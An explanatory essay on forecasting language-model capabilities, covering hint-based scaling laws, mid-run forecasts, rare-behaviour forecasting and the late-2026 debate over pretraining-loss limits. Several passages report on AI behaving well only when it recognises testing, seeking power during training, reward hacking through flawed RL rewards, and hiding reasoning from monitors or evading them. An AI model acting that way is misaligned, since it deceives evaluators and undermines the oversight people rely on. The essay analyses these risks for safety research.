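Delphi, a series of open models built for research on scaling, shows that a task score can rise sharply even when loss is predictable. The Marin team, which developed Delphi, registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance and came within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation than the run itself, according to its model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The largest model, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, later scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while the models below 10^22 FLOPs had all scored between 0.5% and 2%.

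The obvious remedy is a continuous metric. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested this on Delphi by measuring each model's loss on worked solutions to the problems, which reflects how well the model predicted their text. They extrapolated the loss to the largest model and converted it into accuracy. When they fitted both steps to small models alone, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The loss had improved, but there was no way to tell from the small models' scores how low it had to be for a model to solve the problems.

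Adding eleven stronger models from other developers solved this second problem, but the forecasts were still poor. The largest Delphi model lay near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in accuracy. A company training the most capable model yet would also have no stronger models to add.

#### How hints make failures informative

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues, all at Stanford, proposed making the test easier by degrees until the small models could pass some of it. They call the amount of help the hint level, *H*, and *H* = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

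- In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. At *H* = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At *H* = 0.3 it sees 30% of the words.
- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps to choose each token. The researchers add *H* times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the model's own scores, so the teacher's influence grows with *H*.

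For the first two, they removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not simply copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. When shown half the words of the solution, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K. Larger models generally made better use of the same hint, so the hints revealed differences between the small models.

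The researchers then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) · σ(*β*₁*s* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))

Here *s* is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *B* and *A* set the bottom and top of the curve, and *F* is a floor that keeps the score flat until the rise begins. The researchers fit *B*, *A*, *F* and the three *β*s to the data.

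The formula adds the effects of scale and hints, so it treats hints as a substitute for computation. Suppose *β*₁ is 2 and *β*₂ is 6. Raising *H* by 0.5 then adds 3 to the sum, as much as raising *s* by 1.5, which takes about 32 times the computation. A small model with a hint therefore gives information about a much larger model without one. To make a forecast, the researchers put in the large model's computation and set *H* to 0.

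A hint that makes a test easier is useful only if a better model can do more with it. If the researchers had given the right answer on 30% of the questions, every model that scored zero without help would have scored 30%, and the results would not have shown which of them was closer to succeeding.

#### How good the forecasts were

Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to forecast the largest Delphi model's score from models of at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of its computation. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. When they fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the same smaller models' scores without hints, the forecast was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when they included models of up to 10^22 FLOPs.

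When they fitted the ordinary curve to only the three smallest models, its forecast was too high instead. Scores near zero barely constrain the curve, so small fluctuations can make its forecast too high or too low. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on AIME, a mathematics competition. Fitted to the two smallest models, the ordinary curve predicted a score close to 100% for the largest one. The true score was 12%, and the forecast with hints missed it by 3 points.

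The tests covered five model families on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can predict a rise in a task score while its small models are still failing.

To use the method, a developer needs the test itself and a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as models improve. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that is better than the small models and divides text into the same tokens. For Delphi, the team used a Meta model as the teacher, with the solutions in its prompt. For families with no suitable outside teacher, they used one of the family's own larger models, and the forecasts were poor.

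Random variation between training runs also affects the forecasts. The researchers averaged three runs with different random seeds at each size below the largest. Across nine forecasts from different sets of small models, the mean error was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 when they used a single run per size. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that one run can be misleading. The largest model was trained only once, so nobody knows how typical its 25.9% is.

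The choice of comparisons also makes the improvement look larger than a developer should expect. The main results leave out pairs of model family and test in which every model scored above zero, where ordinary forecasts have more information to use. They also leave out pairs in which every model scored zero, on the grounds that the forecast would be trivial. But a developer whose small models all score zero does not know whether the next one will too. The main results therefore provide little evidence about how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. The researchers kept the largest models' scores out of the fits, but those models already existed, so nobody had to commit to a forecast in advance, whereas Marin did so for the loss.

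### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A developer can also forecast task scores after the large run has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, using the histories of 144 training runs. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of a sample text, and predicts the scores over the remaining 80%.

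Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve relating average loss to accuracy. The comparison favored the curve, since the researchers gave it the true loss at each later point. Always guessing a task's average score from the earlier runs gave errors of 2 to 9 points on the main benchmarks, so there was not much room for large errors. About 90% of the improvement came from learning the patterns in past scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

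The network was trained on models of up to 1 billion parameters but also did well on models of up to 12 billion. Each forecast includes a range, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. But Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks where a model picks from a set of answers, not on tasks such as writing a program or a proof. It also needs data from the first fifth of a training run, so a developer can't use it before training starts, but it could help them decide whether to continue.

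### What the forecasts take for granted

All these methods predict performance on an existing test, under that test's conditions. They would therefore miss abilities discovered later, such as chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3.

The forecasts also assume that the developer will train the large model much like the small ones. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, their formula still described the scores on several general tests, but performance on mathematics and programming fell to about chance. A curve fitted to models trained on one mixture of text can therefore be useless for models trained on another. Krajewski and colleagues also tested only one type of network and one set of training methods.

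Their formula covers pretraining, but developers then train their models further, for example to follow instructions or solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes this later training as a source of enormous variability, with teams on the same budget producing very different models. Minerva's record on MATH depended partly on such training.

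## What the dispute means for AI safety

Bowman's conclusions about risk depend on his claim that important abilities are hard to predict. Because of this difficulty, he argued, developers have little influence over exactly which abilities a new model will have. GPT-4, for example, had programming skills that OpenAI was probably hoping for, but it also appeared at first to be able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, an ability OpenAI had to spend significant effort trying to remove. Bowman drew these conclusions in a closing discussion that he described as more speculative than the eight claims, and he warned that other researchers might not broadly share the views in it.

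Bowman added that developers decide whether to release a model without fully knowing what it can do. Users may later find abilities that the developers missed, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to release models quickly, and their techniques for controlling models are weak. He therefore expected the risks to grow substantially and change in kind. Some, such as help with unconventional weapons, may be impossible to contain if people discover them only after release. A model that strategically sought power could be dangerous even during development.

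That last case explains why forecasts matter even though a developer can test the finished model. Testing before release is soon enough for a skill that is dangerous only once the public can use it, but it may be too late for a model that could do harm during training.

The point about influence holds up less well today than the point about awareness. After pretraining, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. So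 developers can now train for many of the abilities they want, though this doesn't let them predict what else a model will learn.

### Schaeffer's reassurance

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The letter warned of ever-larger, unpredictable models "with emergent capabilities". *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, paraphrased Schaeffer's view that his paper might resolve that concern. Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

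The argument about metrics removes much of the reason to think that abilities appear suddenly, because the most striking published jumps often disappeared under another metric. But it doesn't show that new abilities can be forecast, because Schaeffer and his colleagues only rescored existing models. A year later, they published an explanation of why multiple-choice scores had remained so hard to forecast.

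### What an early warning needs

To see a dangerous ability coming from its smaller models, a developer needs all of the following:

- Somebody has thought of the ability.
- A test for it gives graded scores, so that progress shows up before a model succeeds.
- Forecasts on that kind of test have proved accurate.
- Training after pretraining does not break the trend.
- The testers' elicitation is good enough to make the models show what they can do.

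Scaling research cannot identify an ability that nobody has thought of. Each curve of task scores covers only a test that somebody chose to write. Pretraining loss covers every kind of text, but a rare skill barely affects it because it is an average. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on some dangerous skill, and a larger model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.7% to nearly 100%. The loss on them falls from 5 to almost 0, but the average loss falls by only 0.00005. Even a prediction error of 0.2%, the margin that Marin achieved for Delphi, is 0.004 on a loss of 2, or 80 times the effect of the new skill.

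Graded scores are often available, as the 2023 work on metrics showed. The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used can also provide information about models that fail a test completely. But the hints are based on worked solutions, and for a dangerous skill, testers would have to write hazardous instructions themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

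Forecasts have come within a few percentage points of the actual scores on some mathematics and general-knowledge tests. This is encouraging, but the forecasts did not cover dangerous abilities. They also provide little of the evidence about false alarms that a developer would want before halting a training run.

Training after pretraining clearly can break the trend. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, according to Anthropic figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The three models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

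Good elicitation is hard to verify, because a model may fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the prompt didn't bring it out. Bowman wrote that successes on well-designed tests are much more reliable evidence than failures. This is a problem for safety, where a developer usually hopes to show that a model *cannot* do something. He also warned that more capable models are better at recognizing the circumstances of their training, and so may learn to behave as expected only in those circumstances. If this tendency increases with scale, test scores could level off while the underlying ability keeps improving.

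### How steady progress can change risk quickly

Even if all these conditions held, a developer might have little time to act. Suppose a harmful project takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the project 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Raising its reliability to 97% per step increases the completion rate to 74%. For a 50-step project, the same improvement would increase the completion rate from 0.5% to 22%.

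This is the *p*^*L* effect again, but here it describes the danger itself. If nine correct steps out of ten produce a harmless failure, the all-or-nothing score is an appropriate metric. Partial credit is still useful for forecasting. A developer who knew that per-step reliability was heading from 90% to 97% could calculate the jump in completed projects in advance, whereas one who tracked only completions would see it afterward.

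The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. It also covers only a single attempt. Someone who can tell when an attempt has failed, and can make three independent attempts, already has a 72% chance of success with the weaker model. If a project is easy to repeat, the danger therefore comes earlier than the single-attempt score suggests, and the later rise is less abrupt.

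### Forecasting behavior as well as test scores

Bowman wrote about unpredictable behaviors, while most forecasting research measures accuracy on benchmarks. Accuracy shows whether a model can do something when asked, but not whether it will deceive a user or how often it will agree to a harmful request.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addressed how often a model will behave harmfully. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, it will pass a test of 10,000 requests about 99% of the time. Over a billion requests from the public, it would give about a thousand harmful answers. For each test request, the researchers estimated the probability of a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so they could use a small test to forecast the results of a much larger one. Their forecasts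 worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The behaviors included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

This is a forecast of the kind of behavior that Bowman worried about, and it could prevent some surprises after release. But it extrapolates from fewer requests to more requests for the same model, so it gives no information about a larger model that the developer has yet to train. It also requires someone to specify the behavior in advance.

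Evidence about how harmful behavior changes with scale is thinner. Kaplan published results of an automated audit for misaligned behavior in four Claude models that had gone through later training at about the same time. According to 机器之心, the scores improved with the size and strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be part of why it behaved better. Four models compared after training are also too few to show that anyone could have forecast a fifth model's score.

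### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In late 2026 the two companies publicly debated whether loss could serve as a safety limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on November 22 that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

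Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve is still a limit. But the principle will restrain nobody until companies agree on numerical limits and on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

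Pachocki's case has an advantage over task forecasts because a developer can set a limit on loss without naming the abilities it fears. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects transformative new capabilities when the loss (log-perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him admitting that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". Bowman's paper had described the same uncertainty three and a half years earlier.

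According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the broader claim that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's early forecast of GPT-4's programming score is a partial exception, but no published forecast predicts the losses at which a wide range of abilities will appear.

The loss itself has also become harder to predict for a given date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. Losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If the recent rate continued, the company would reach Pachocki's range in roughly two and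 a half to four months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

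The most important is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models illustrate this, in figures reported by 机器之心:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

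In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this carried over to the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly because a cap would push companies to put more effort into other improvements.

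Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. They could change how they finish pretraining, or train toward a different objective, so that the loss looked worse while the final product stayed just as good. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a product score worse on capability tests, by contrast, would usually mean either selling a worse product or lying about it.

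Loss is also hard to compare between companies, even when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on the test text.

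Kaplan also fears that a cap would drive companies toward smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can encourage a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. This argument relies partly on his audit of the four Claude models, so the audit's weaknesses affect it too. On the other side, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects monitoring models to improve too.

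His objections are strong against using loss as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which also refers to "other measurements". Kaplan himself would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### High benchmark scores and real work

Capability scores also have gaps. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research organization Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's regular work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its benchmark index.

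In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give some reasons why a model's benchmark scores can differ from its performance on real work. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools. In their October test, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The tasks all came from Epoch, so the results may not apply to other organizations. Still, even a perfect forecast of a model's index score would not show how well it does real work.

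The dispute matters for the safety policies that many companies have adopted. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of capability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued in a call for proposals that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

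Some precautions do not require anyone to know in advance what a model will be able to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access similar to that of employees and can examine models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested waiting some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for research on AI capabilities. Both measures still depend on testers finding the model's capabilities in time.
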